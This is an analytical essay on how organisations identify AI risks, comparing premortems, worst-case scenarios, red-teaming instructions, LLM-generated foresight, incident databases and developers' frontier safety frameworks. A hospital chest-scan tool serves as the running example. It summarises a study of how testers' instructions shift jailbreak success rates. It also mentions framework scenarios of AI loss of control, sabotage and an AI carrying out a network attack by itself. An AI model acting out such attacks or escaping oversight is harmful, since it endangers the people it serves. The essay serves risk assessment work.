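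The third experiment is the closest to an impact assessment form, because students wrote both a best case and a worst case. A comparison group wrote neither. The students who wrote scenarios finished much closer to their worst-case dates than to their best-case dates, yet their predictions followed the best case. These predictions did not differ significantly from the comparison group's, whichever scenario they wrote first. Each group had only about 33 students and their predictions varied a lot, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

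The order did affect the scenarios themselves. The two imagined finishing times were 1.7 days apart on average when students began with the best case and 3.4 days apart when they began with the worst. Outside raters also found the scenarios less plausible when the worst case came first. An assessor who wants extreme possibilities might therefore ask for the worst case first, while one who wants scenarios that colleagues will believe might start with the best. Newby-Clark and colleagues do not report how many problems these paired scenarios contained, so we don't know whether writing a best case makes people list fewer dangers in the worst case.

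Perhaps the students ignored their worst cases because they found them far-fetched. To check this, the researchers asked 98 people to write scenarios about sending in their tax returns, and told some of them to make a pessimistic scenario plausible. Plausible pessimistic scenarios affected the writers' predictions no more than implausible ones did. Another 98 people then each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would send in the return. Those who read an optimistic scenario predicted 22 days before the deadline, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6 days before.

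Readers thus took seriously the bad scenarios that the writers had ignored, but they overreacted. Where the actual dates were known, readers of pessimistic scenarios predicted that the writers would finish 6 days before the deadline, and the writers finished about 13 days before it. Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers were motivated to believe that things would go well. The readers also knew less about the writers' circumstances, which could explain some of the difference.

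Pairing a best case with a worst case is therefore a reasonable way to list problems, but a poor way to make a team less optimistic about its own project. The chest-scan team could write the worst case and let people from another department judge how seriously to take it. However, these experiments involved individuals with personal deadlines, and a hospital team whose members disagree might respond differently.

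The number of answers a form requests may matter too. Some psychologists have proposed that people judge how likely a failure is partly by how easily they can think of reasons for it. If so, someone asked for twelve ways a system could fail might list more risks than someone asked for three, but find the task harder and conclude that failure is less likely.

### Failure compared with the worst case

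A thesis project that Veinott supervised at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a worst-case question. In one experiment, 72 people used one or the other to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods, but their distribution across categories did. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them. Those who used the premortem gave more reasons than those who used the worst-case question, and the kinds of reasons again differed.

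Whoever writes the form can't safely assume that asking about failure is the same as asking about the worst case. The second result may be the better guide for a hospital buying its first AI tool, because most of the people filling in the form will be unfamiliar with the tool. But the experiments compared the number and kinds of reasons people gave, so they don't show which question leads people to identify more serious risks.

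### Instructions for red-teaming

Red-teaming depends almost entirely on misuse scenarios, since the testers act as someone trying to make a system do harm. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the testers' instructions influence the results. It first reviews 228 past exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated.

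The instructions varied in thirteen ways, including their length, whether they gave examples and whether they defined harm. Some were just a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Testers had half an hour in some exercises and two weeks in others. Two teams looking for the same kind of harm in the same system could therefore have received almost entirely different instructions.

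Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation using five real sets of instructions written for human testers, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three areas of risk (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five publicly downloadable models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. Of these 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced a usable response. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged whether each attack had succeeded.

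| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Named a broad area of risk | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of making the instructions more specific depended on the kind of harm. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7 per cent. The best-protected of the five models blocked more attacks when the instructions named a severe physical harm, so some of the effect came from models refusing.

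The figures for length, examples and definitions are less reliable. The researchers deliberately varied the area of risk and the level of detail, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets it came from. The sets with examples may therefore have worked better for some other reason. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a more advanced commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

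Feffer and colleagues conclude that the coverage of a red-teaming exercise is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". Using a statistical model, they estimate that a typical change in the area of risk multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the AI model under test. From a starting success rate of 17 per cent, the first change would raise the rate to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent.

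But a success rate doesn't measure coverage, because a hundred successful attacks could all exploit the same weakness. The differences between areas may also arise mainly because models are better protected against some harms than others. It seems safe to draw the more modest conclusion that readers need to know what testers were told to look for before taking a low number of harms found as a sign of safety. The simulation also included no human testers, who might interpret or ignore their instructions in ways that a language model doesn't.

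All 45 versions asked only for attacks, not for harm the system could do when it works as designed or breaks down. The study therefore can't show whether asking about misuse finds different risks from asking about the best case, the worst case or failure.

### How much evidence each question has

The evidence is strongest for the failure question, because Gallop's teams found better risks and more of the problems that a real project had missed. But this evidence is for the premortem as a whole, and may not apply to a box on a form labelled "What happens if the system fails?"

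There is also direct evidence that a worst-case question makes people list many more problems than a best-case or realistic one. It is less clear whether it helps them find unfamiliar risks. Nahar and colleagues' severe stories were also surprising and detailed, so we can't tell from them whether severity alone helps. No one has tested asking for the worst case when the system works as designed, which was the wording that looked most useful for the chest-scan tool.

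Participants in Newby-Clark and colleagues' experiment identified almost no problems in response to the best-case question alone. None of these experiments included the follow-up questions about who might miss out and what success depends on.

Only argument supports asking a separate question about misuse. The auditors and the simulated red-teamers all had instructions to look for misuse, so neither study had a group that could have overlooked it. The argument is still good, since the students hardly mentioned problems until someone asked, and a hospital team may be just as unlikely to mention, unless asked, that an insurer could misuse the ranks.

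## Are the additional risks real?

Asking more questions gives a team a longer list, but some of the additions may be far-fetched, trivial or already on the list in different words. Suppose scenarios add ten risks to the chest-scan team's list, of which nine are elaborate plots by hackers and the tenth is the month-long backlog. The exercise was still worthwhile if someone notices that the backlog is the one that matters.

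It is hard to judge whether the additional risks are real, because a risk can be real even if the harm never happens. A team can ask people how plausible a scenario seems, as La Malfa and colleagues asked workers about scenarios from their own occupations. It can also look for similar incidents, or check whether a second method finds the same risk. People's judgements are the easiest evidence to collect, but a well-told scenario can distort them.

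### Why detail is persuasive

An event is always at least as likely as any special case of it:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Floods of all kinds must be at least as likely as floods caused by earthquakes, because the first group includes the second. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people's estimates often break this rule. In 1982 they asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul about events that might happen the following year. Some judged an event on its own, and others judged the same event together with a possible cause.

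| Event | Who judged it | Average estimate, event alone | Average estimate, event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California) |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (a Russian invasion of Poland) |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (a dramatic rise in oil prices) |

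Most of the forecasters were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still rated a diplomatic break more than three times as likely when the question also included an invasion.

Nobody saw both versions of these questions, so nobody could notice the contradiction. But people make the same mistake when they can compare the two. In another test, 115 students read about a man picked at random from a health survey and chose which of two statements was more probable. Fifty-eight per cent chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". In a different group, the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, and only 29 per cent made the error. A believable link between the two facts therefore seems to cause much of the error, and a good scenario consists largely of such links.

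The chest-scan team might thus judge "a scanner update changes the images, and the tool ranks collapsed lungs as routine" more likely than "the tool ranks collapsed lungs as routine", although the second covers every possible cause, including an update. The team could also underestimate the total danger. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios bias people towards outcomes reached by a few likely steps and away from outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. If the tool could fail in twenty independent ways, each with a 2 per cent chance in a year, none would make an impressive story, but the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

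According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when the questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. The objection has some merit, since Tversky and Kahneman found ways of asking that reduced the error. However, when they asked 147 students for percentages of the men in the health survey, 65 per cent still gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The hospital could reasonably ask "In how many of 100 hospitals like ours would this happen?", but it shouldn't expect the wording to solve the problem.

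### Tetlock's forecasters

Philip Tetlock, who studied political forecasts for almost twenty years, tested whether scenarios make experts more accurate. He reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes one exercise on whether Canada would break up, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec.

The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 1.0, as they should. They then gave probabilities for the same question divided into many smaller scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness. The total rose to 1.58 on average.

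The effect was largest among the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, but here their open-mindedness worked against them. Even after their estimates were adjusted to add up to one, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. According to Econlib (2006), which also mentions a similar exercise on Japan's economy, the experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Tetlock's explanation was that vivid scenarios make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

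Collins thinks that people who recommend scenarios, premortems and red-teaming should take this result into account. Their best reply is that identifying risks doesn't require estimating probabilities. An expert who overestimates the probability that Canada will break up has still thought of ways it could happen.

Tversky and Kahneman make much the same distinction. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but consider them highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. In one of their simplest experiments, a narrower cue helped people find examples but misled them about how common the examples were. Students had a minute to list seven-letter words. Those asked for words ending in "ing" produced 6.4 on average, while those asked for words with "n" as the sixth letter produced 2.9, although every "ing" word also meets the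 second description. When other students estimated how many such words would appear in four pages of a novel, the typical answers were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

The reply is largely right, but it assumes that a team can list risks without judging their likelihood. The New Zealand form doesn't allow this because it is limited to realistic cases. A team with two hours to discuss forty scenarios also has only three minutes for each, and a dramatic story about hackers may take ten and leave none for the backlog.

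It still makes sense to include far-fetched scenarios in the list. Considering one takes the team a few minutes, whereas leaving out the backlog could leave patients waiting for weeks. NOPSEMA's advice to keep identification separate from the later stages helps with this. Whoever estimates the probabilities should also estimate the total risk before reading the individual stories, so that they can check whether the separate estimates add up to more than the total.

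Training may also help. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later forecasting project in which some forecasters learned to consider best and worst cases and to make sure that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 per cent. Others learned probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins calls it a rare example of training that helps people overcome their biases.

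### Language models, experts and laypeople

If scenarios can make unlikely events look likely, it matters who writes them and who judges them. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared risks identified by language models, experts and laypeople, who all used the same method, the Futures Wheel. The participant writes an event in the middle of a page, asks what would happen next, and then repeats the question for each answer. In the third round, participants look for effects on society. For example, if families start talking to an AI imitation of a dead relative, some may quarrel over who controls it, and the courts may eventually have too many such cases.

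This imitation, or "griefbot", was one of four AI uses in the study. The others were a chatbot companion, which is already in wide use; a soft toy that answers children's science questions; and an imaginary app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying.

The researchers ran the method thirty times for each use, with six simulated participants per run, all copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model. In a first pilot, over 90 per cent of the third-round consequences were risks rather than benefits. The researchers then gave each copy a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. Risks then made up about 37 per cent of the consequences for the toy and 53 per cent for the griefbot.

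A one-word change in attitude can greatly alter the number of risks a model produces, so that number is poor evidence of how dangerous a product is. Someone could make a product look dangerous by using six alarmed participants, and its manufacturer could use six enthusiastic ones to make it look safer. A model's tendency to report problems may be useful for risk identification, but the user needs to know about it.

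After duplicates were removed, an average run produced 27 different risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. The human participants, 42 experts and 42 laypeople, worked individually. Without AI, experts named between 7 and 17 risks per use and laypeople between 14 and 20. When they could use a language model, experts named 23 to 32 and laypeople 13 to 23. These counts are uncertain because the published lists include only 5 to 11 risks per use from experts working without AI and 4 to 13 from laypeople. Even so, people without help nearly always named fewer risks than the simulated participants.

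Two further groups of experts, one of 170 and one of 120, rated how likely each risk was and whether it was systemic, meaning it could have wide effects on society. They did not know the source of each risk. The table gives the average ratings for three of the uses.

| | Simulated participants | People without AI | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy: ratings of "systemic" | 86% | 68% | 54% |
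| Toy: likelihood, out of 5 | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Griefbot: ratings of "systemic" | 78% | 52% | 66% |
| Griefbot: likelihood, out of 5 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Assisted-dying app: ratings of "systemic" | 78% | 63% | 63% |
| Assisted-dying app: likelihood, out of 5 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.69 |

Fröhling and colleagues say in their summary that experts' risks were less systemic but "judged more likely". The ratings support only the first claim. Risks identified by people never scored more than a few hundredths of a point higher for likelihood, and the griefbot risks identified by people without AI scored much lower. The raters also thought the simulated participants' risks were somewhat more severe for all three uses, though not every difference was statistically significant.

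The way the language models phrased the risks may have contributed to this apparently good result. One layperson wrote "Loneliness / vicious cycle" about the griefbot. The simulated participants wrote that loneliness would increase "among large segments of society" and lead to widespread public health problems and more deaths. The harm is much the same, but the second version sounds more systemic. The researchers had also told the simulated participants to look for systemic consequences in the last round and given them a definition.

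The longer version also joins a cause to an effect. By Tversky and Kahneman's rule, it can't be more likely than loneliness alone, but raters may find it more convincing. High likelihood ratings therefore don't show that the model found likelier risks. The ratings are also only opinions about the future, and for the assisted-dying app there is no product to check them against.

Interviews with seven specialists ("domain leaders" in the study) give a better idea of which additions were useful. They considered most of the simulated participants' risks systemic, and one said they had never thought about a few of the listed risks in that way. But the specialists rejected some risks as too vague, and others because the technology would not plausibly cause them. One doubted that griefbots could bring about "a collapse of social cohesion". Another dismissed data breaches because they can happen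 with any AI system.

The specialists added 19 risks, which were often more concrete. For instance, a child might tell only the toy about abuse, so no school or police officer hears of it. An assisted-dying app could create a grey market in drugs. A hospital could investigate risks like these much more easily than "reduced global workforce competitiveness", a phrase from one of the simulated participants' risks for the toy.

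None of the simulated participants, experts or laypeople named an environmental risk for any of the four uses. Only the specialists did, mentioning waste from mass-produced toys. A larger model would probably have missed these risks too. In trial runs, GPT-5 produced about 50 per cent more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but every model tested left out environmental effects almost entirely. The news stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected had the same gap, so it isn't peculiar to this method.

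Fröhling and colleagues recommend using language models for breadth and experts for judgement. The results support the first part fairly well, but the specialists also found risks that the model had missed, which suggests that experts should help identify risks as well as judge them. The hospital could ask radiologists, emergency doctors and patients to write scenarios before they see any generated ones, then use a model to extend the list and let people who know the department remove vague or implausible scenarios. It would still need a published list for subjects such as the environment, which none of these writers is likely to raise.

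### Incidents as a yardstick

Recorded incidents are not a matter of opinion, because the harm has already happened. In 2025, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues used them in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* to check what developers and researchers worry about. They collected about 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and most of those sections were empty templates or copies of other cards. Removing the duplicates left 2,863 different risks.

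They then compared three sources: every risk mentioned in the cards, including copies; 967 risks from an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository; and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. The table shows five of the Repository's seven domains.

| Risk domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
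| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the risks developers wrote about fell in the other two domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44 per cent of their risks and 27 per cent of incidents, while system failures and limitations made up 37 per cent of their risks and 24 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation, partly because these depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 per cent of incidents.

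The conclusion is convincing for developers, who would have benefited from a misuse question. It is weaker for researchers, because 17 per cent is not far below 22, and a language model did some of the sorting. When Rao and colleagues tested this model on the Repository's entries, its labels matched the existing ones 83 per cent of the time.

Shares are also a poor measure of coverage, because a list needs only one entry on fraud to include the risk, however many frauds occur. All seven domains appear in all three sources, so neither group missed a whole domain. An entry may still be too vague to be useful. One model card warned that a video generator "outputs realistic faces", which is true but would not lead many people to think of a particular scam.

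The incident record also has gaps. A harm gets into the database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and reports it to the media, and a contributor then submits the story. All of this happened after a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. But if a patient's cancer spread while a scan went unread for a month, the harm might go unnoticed, because nobody would know that an earlier reading could have helped. Rao and colleagues point out that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so they are less likely to reach the news.

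Uneven reporting can make the more common harms look less important. Suppose AI tools in hospitals cause 10 sudden harms and 100 slow ones in a year. If half the sudden harms and 1 per cent of the slow ones reach the database, it will contain five sudden harms and one slow one, so slow harms will look a fifth as common as sudden ones when they are actually ten times as common.

Rao and colleagues therefore regard researchers' interest in social and environmental harms as forward-looking rather than misplaced. They may be right, but the database can't confirm this because slow harms are missing from it, just as imaginary ones are. A matching incident shows that a scenario is possible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, especially for a new product.

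A method could also score well on past incidents just because its list of risks was written with knowledge of them. People who write taxonomies follow the news, and language models are trained on it. It would be fairer to test a method on incidents that happened after its list was complete.

The hospital's own records are probably a better check than the news. At the warfarin service, for example, earlier investigations exposed problems that both workshops had missed. For slow harms, though, the hospital may have to collect the evidence deliberately, for instance by recording each week's longest wait.

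### Estimating what two methods both missed

A team can use the overlap between two incomplete lists of risks to estimate how many real risks there are in total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose scenarios find 30 risks, a checklist finds 20, and 10 risks are on both lists. The checklist has found 10 of the 30 scenario risks, or a third. If it is equally good at finding all the other risks, its 20 risks must be a third of the total, so there are 60. In general, if the methods find a and b risks and share m:

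N = a × b ÷ m = 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 different risks, which leaves about 20 that neither method found.

The calculation assumes that a risk found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This is rarely true, because some risks are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone. Suppose there are really 100 risks, 40 obvious and 60 obscure, and the two methods find risks independently within each group.

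| | Obvious risks | Obscure risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risks | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Scenarios find | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| The checklist finds | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Both find, on average | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |

The team sees the same figures as before, 30, 20 and 10, and again estimates that there are 60 risks. But the true number is 100, so it has missed 60 risks instead of 20, and about 50 of those are obscure. The estimate is too low because both methods tend to find the obvious risks, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

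Risks that neither method could find don't affect the estimate. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, the language model and the laypeople both missed every environmental risk, so comparing their lists would not show that these risks were missing.

Other errors make the estimate too high. Far-fetched risks are unlikely to appear on both lists, so they add to a or b without adding to m. If 5 of the checklist's 20 risks could not happen at this hospital and none of them is on the scenario list, the estimate should be 30 × 15 ÷ 10 = 45 instead of 60. Two methods that focus on different subjects will also share few risks, which raises the estimate even if together they find nearly everything.

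The estimate also depends on what counts as the same risk. The two warfarin workshops found 61 and 72 risks, with about 16 full matches and 12 partial ones. The formula puts the number of risks missed by both workshops at about 50 if partial matches count in full, and about 150 if they don't count at all.

The estimate is therefore too rough to show that a list is nearly complete, but a small overlap is a good reason to keep looking for more risks. Before using the estimate, the hospital should remove the implausible entries and decide what counts as a match.

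## How rules and developers combine categories and scenarios

An organisation can use a list of categories to decide what it must consider, and scenarios to work out what each category means for its own system. People who recommend this argue that the list sets a minimum, so that nobody forgets privacy, and that the scenarios make it harder to tick an entry without thinking. For the chest-scan tool, one category on the list is "overreliance and unsafe use", and a scenario for it is the emergency doctor who sends a patient home because of a low rank.

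This works for risks that have a category. The month-long wait for low-ranked scans had no obvious place among the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains, so a team could write a careful scenario for each subdomain and still miss it. An organisation that combines the two methods also needs a way to find risks that aren't on the list, which is where developers' published policies are weakest.

### The EU code of practice

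The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, because these models could cause very large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

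The code is voluntary, but the legal duties are binding. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them starting a year later.

A company that follows the chapter always has to consider four risks:

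- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for risks beyond the four fixed ones and list them under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include privacy, mental health, concentration of power and the environment. It considers incidents, near misses and outside information such as research, expert panels or interviews with the public. It then examines the nature and possible sources of each risk. The chapter lists 37 possible sources, from an ability to evade human oversight to the number of people using the model. The company keeps the systemic risks and develops scenarios for each of them and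 for the four fixed risks.

The chapter gives little guidance on what a scenario should contain. It defines a scenario as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", and sets no standard for the number of scenarios or their level of detail beyond "appropriate". A company could probably argue that a few sentences are enough.

But the scenarios affect the tests that follow. Suppose the risk is harmful manipulation, and in the company's scenario a campaign group uses the model to chat with undecided voters for weeks while posing as their neighbours. The company's testers must at least match the skill of the people misusing the model in the scenario, so they can't just ask the model for one persuasive leaflet. If the scenario featured a lone amateur, an easier test might be enough. The European Commission also wants companies to build on their scenarios when they model how each risk could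 lead to harm.

A company can skip independent outside testing for a risk if its new model is at least about as safe as an earlier one it has already assessed. One condition is that the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that imagines fewer scenarios may have to test less. The other conditions limit the problem somewhat, because the new model must also score no higher on relevant capability tests and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

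The chapter also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. This is useful, but it is part of analysing risks that the company has already identified. A tester studying cyberattacks might come across an unrelated danger, and the company could add that danger the next time it repeats the whole process. However, the chapter doesn't set up a separate search for new kinds of risk at this stage.

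Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, which comments on the code's first draft, warned that focusing on the draft's chosen categories could leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. It also objected to addressing such risks by looking only at the model and not its context. The final text partly addresses this with its wider search and long list of examples. A company with limited staff will still start with the four risks it can't leave out.

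A hospital should not rely on the code to identify the risks of its chest-scan tool. Even if a supplier built the tool on a general-purpose model, the model's developer would be looking for risks that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and affect the European market at scale. A queue with no limit on waiting times is not such a risk, so the hospital would have to find that problem itself.

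### Standards and laws that start elsewhere

The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, starts from the setting in which people will use a system. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations specify why they are developing the system, what it requires, who has a stake in it and which features of the context matter. NIST also allows for profiles that adapt the guidance to a sector such as healthcare. For the chest-scan tool, asking who has a stake could be the most valuable step, because a team that listed "patients with low-ranked scans" would already be close to discovering the backlog, even without a risk category or a scenario.

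ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so it would include the emergency doctors' habit of reading the ranks as diagnoses. Like NIST's framework, it suits a hospital better than the EU chapter does because it concerns a system in use and not only the model inside it.

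A standard can require developers to consider foreseeable misuse, but someone still has to work out what that misuse might be, which is easier for a tool with a single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for advanced general-purpose systems, whose abilities depend on how people word their requests and which other software they connect.

California, New York and Illinois instead set a minimum by the size of the harm. Their laws define a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares leading AI companies, uses these laws as background for its grades.

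The "single incident" requirement can exclude harm that is large only in total. Suppose 500 hospitals used the same ranking software and each lost one patient a year because of long waits. Those 500 deaths would be ten times the threshold, but no single incident would come near it. This exclusion fits the laws' focus on catastrophes, but it becomes a problem if a developer looks only for risks that meet the legal definition.

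### Twelve companies' frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that had appeared. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

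The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A score of 0 means that the framework does not mention the practice, 10 that it barely acknowledges it, 25 that it addresses it partially, 50 that it addresses it moderately with important gaps, and 100 that its description is exemplary. The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting the criteria by importance. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the results.

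The median score for risk identification was 16 per cent, which means that the typical framework's description of identification falls between barely acknowledged and partially addressed. The score doesn't measure the share of risks that companies find, because the researchers had no list of real risks to compare with. Cohere, Naver and Microsoft scored lowest, at 7 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 32 per cent. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent.

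Nine of the twelve companies tracked two to four domains of known risk, usually some combination of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Few explained why they had left others out. Cohere did, saying it excluded autonomous and self-replicating AI because studies of such risks often lack clear accounts of how the harm would happen.

Cohere's reason is understandable, but it could become circular. If a company won't add a category until someone has written a convincing scenario for it, and asks staff to write scenarios only for existing categories, it may never add the new category.

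Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI breaks into a well-protected company network and carries out the whole attack by itself to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets. Meta also wrote that the ability to complete difficult hacking exercises as reliably as a professional would make this possible. xAI listed five steps in developing a biological or chemical weapon where an AI might help. These are scenarios in Touzet and colleagues' strict sense, not stories about a particular patient or journalist.

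On unknown risks, every company scored 10 per cent or less. Amazon and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and Nvidia mentioned testing for emerging ones, but none described a process for finding a new risk domain. No company committed to revising its scenarios in light of red-team findings, so a surprising discovery might lead to a fix without changing the company's view of what could go wrong. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) counts predefined risks among the concrete mechanisms that such frameworks have introduced, but predefined risks don't help companies find unknown ones.

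The scores describe companies' documents, which may not match their practice. A company may search for new risks every week without publishing how, or promise a search and never carry it out. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing its properties, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. They also checked whether a process was present, not how good it was. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

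Some low scores may also reflect a different purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing only on catastrophe. Cohere had one of the lowest scores for identifying risks but the highest for explaining how it decides which risks are most likely and severe. A company that sells software to businesses might reasonably care more about a biased hiring tool than a rogue superintelligence, but it still needs a way to find risks it hasn't thought of.

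### Newer frameworks

Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the versions of these documents in force in November 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published new versions, while OpenAI and xAI had not changed theirs. The table gives the position in June 2026, based on the Future of Life Institute's account.

| Company | Main risks covered | How it looks for other risks | How it uses scenarios |
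|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, sabotage and loss of control, automated AI research | Literature, experts, its own research, monitoring and incidents, with no specific search for new domains before release | Describes how its models might pose threats in reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself | Red-teaming, and rewards for people who report flaws | Tracks a risk only if there is a causal path to severe harm |
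| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI | A promise to keep assessing whether other domains matter | Looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, by an unspecified method |
| Meta | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Exercises to judge whether new capabilities bring new risks | Holds expert workshops to find new outcomes and scenarios, then designs tests for them |
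| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | No specific process | Sets out steps towards biological and chemical weapons, but not for other risks |

The lists have become somewhat longer. Anthropic's compliance framework now covers manipulation, so its main headings match the EU code's four fixed risks. Shared headings make companies easier to compare, but they also make all the companies more likely to overlook the same things.

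Developers have made less progress on finding new domains. Google DeepMind promises to look for them but gives no method. OpenAI's measures are intended to find weaknesses and new threats across its systems, which may not reveal a new kind of harm. Meta comes closest to using scenarios to extend the list, because its workshops can identify new catastrophic outcomes as well as new ways that known ones could happen.

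But Meta then applies four tests. An outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible at present without general-purpose AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". To count as plausible, it must have a causal path and at least one scenario that Meta can simulate. These tests keep the list manageable, but they could exclude risks that experts raise in workshops. A harm that builds up slowly will often fail the last test, and a harm that depends on how thousands of people change their habits is hard to simulate.

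Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had published no framework of their own. The three Chinese companies among them had signed national commitments that include simulating risk scenarios, but mainly to find security weaknesses in their infrastructure.

Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the 2026 edition, the grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B− and Meta's from D+ to C−, while Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D+ to D. These grades cover the whole framework, not just risk identification. They are also a rough measure, since the experts on the panel choose their own weights, one of the experts was new, and xAI's grade fell although its framework had not changed. A one-step rise is therefore weak evidence that a company has become better at finding risks, and the table is more informative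 than the grades.

### Which should come first

The EU code and most of the companies start with categories and write scenarios afterwards. This order helps a regulator, who can be sure that every company has considered the same four risks. A team that starts with scenarios might, for example, write twenty about late diagnosis and none about privacy.

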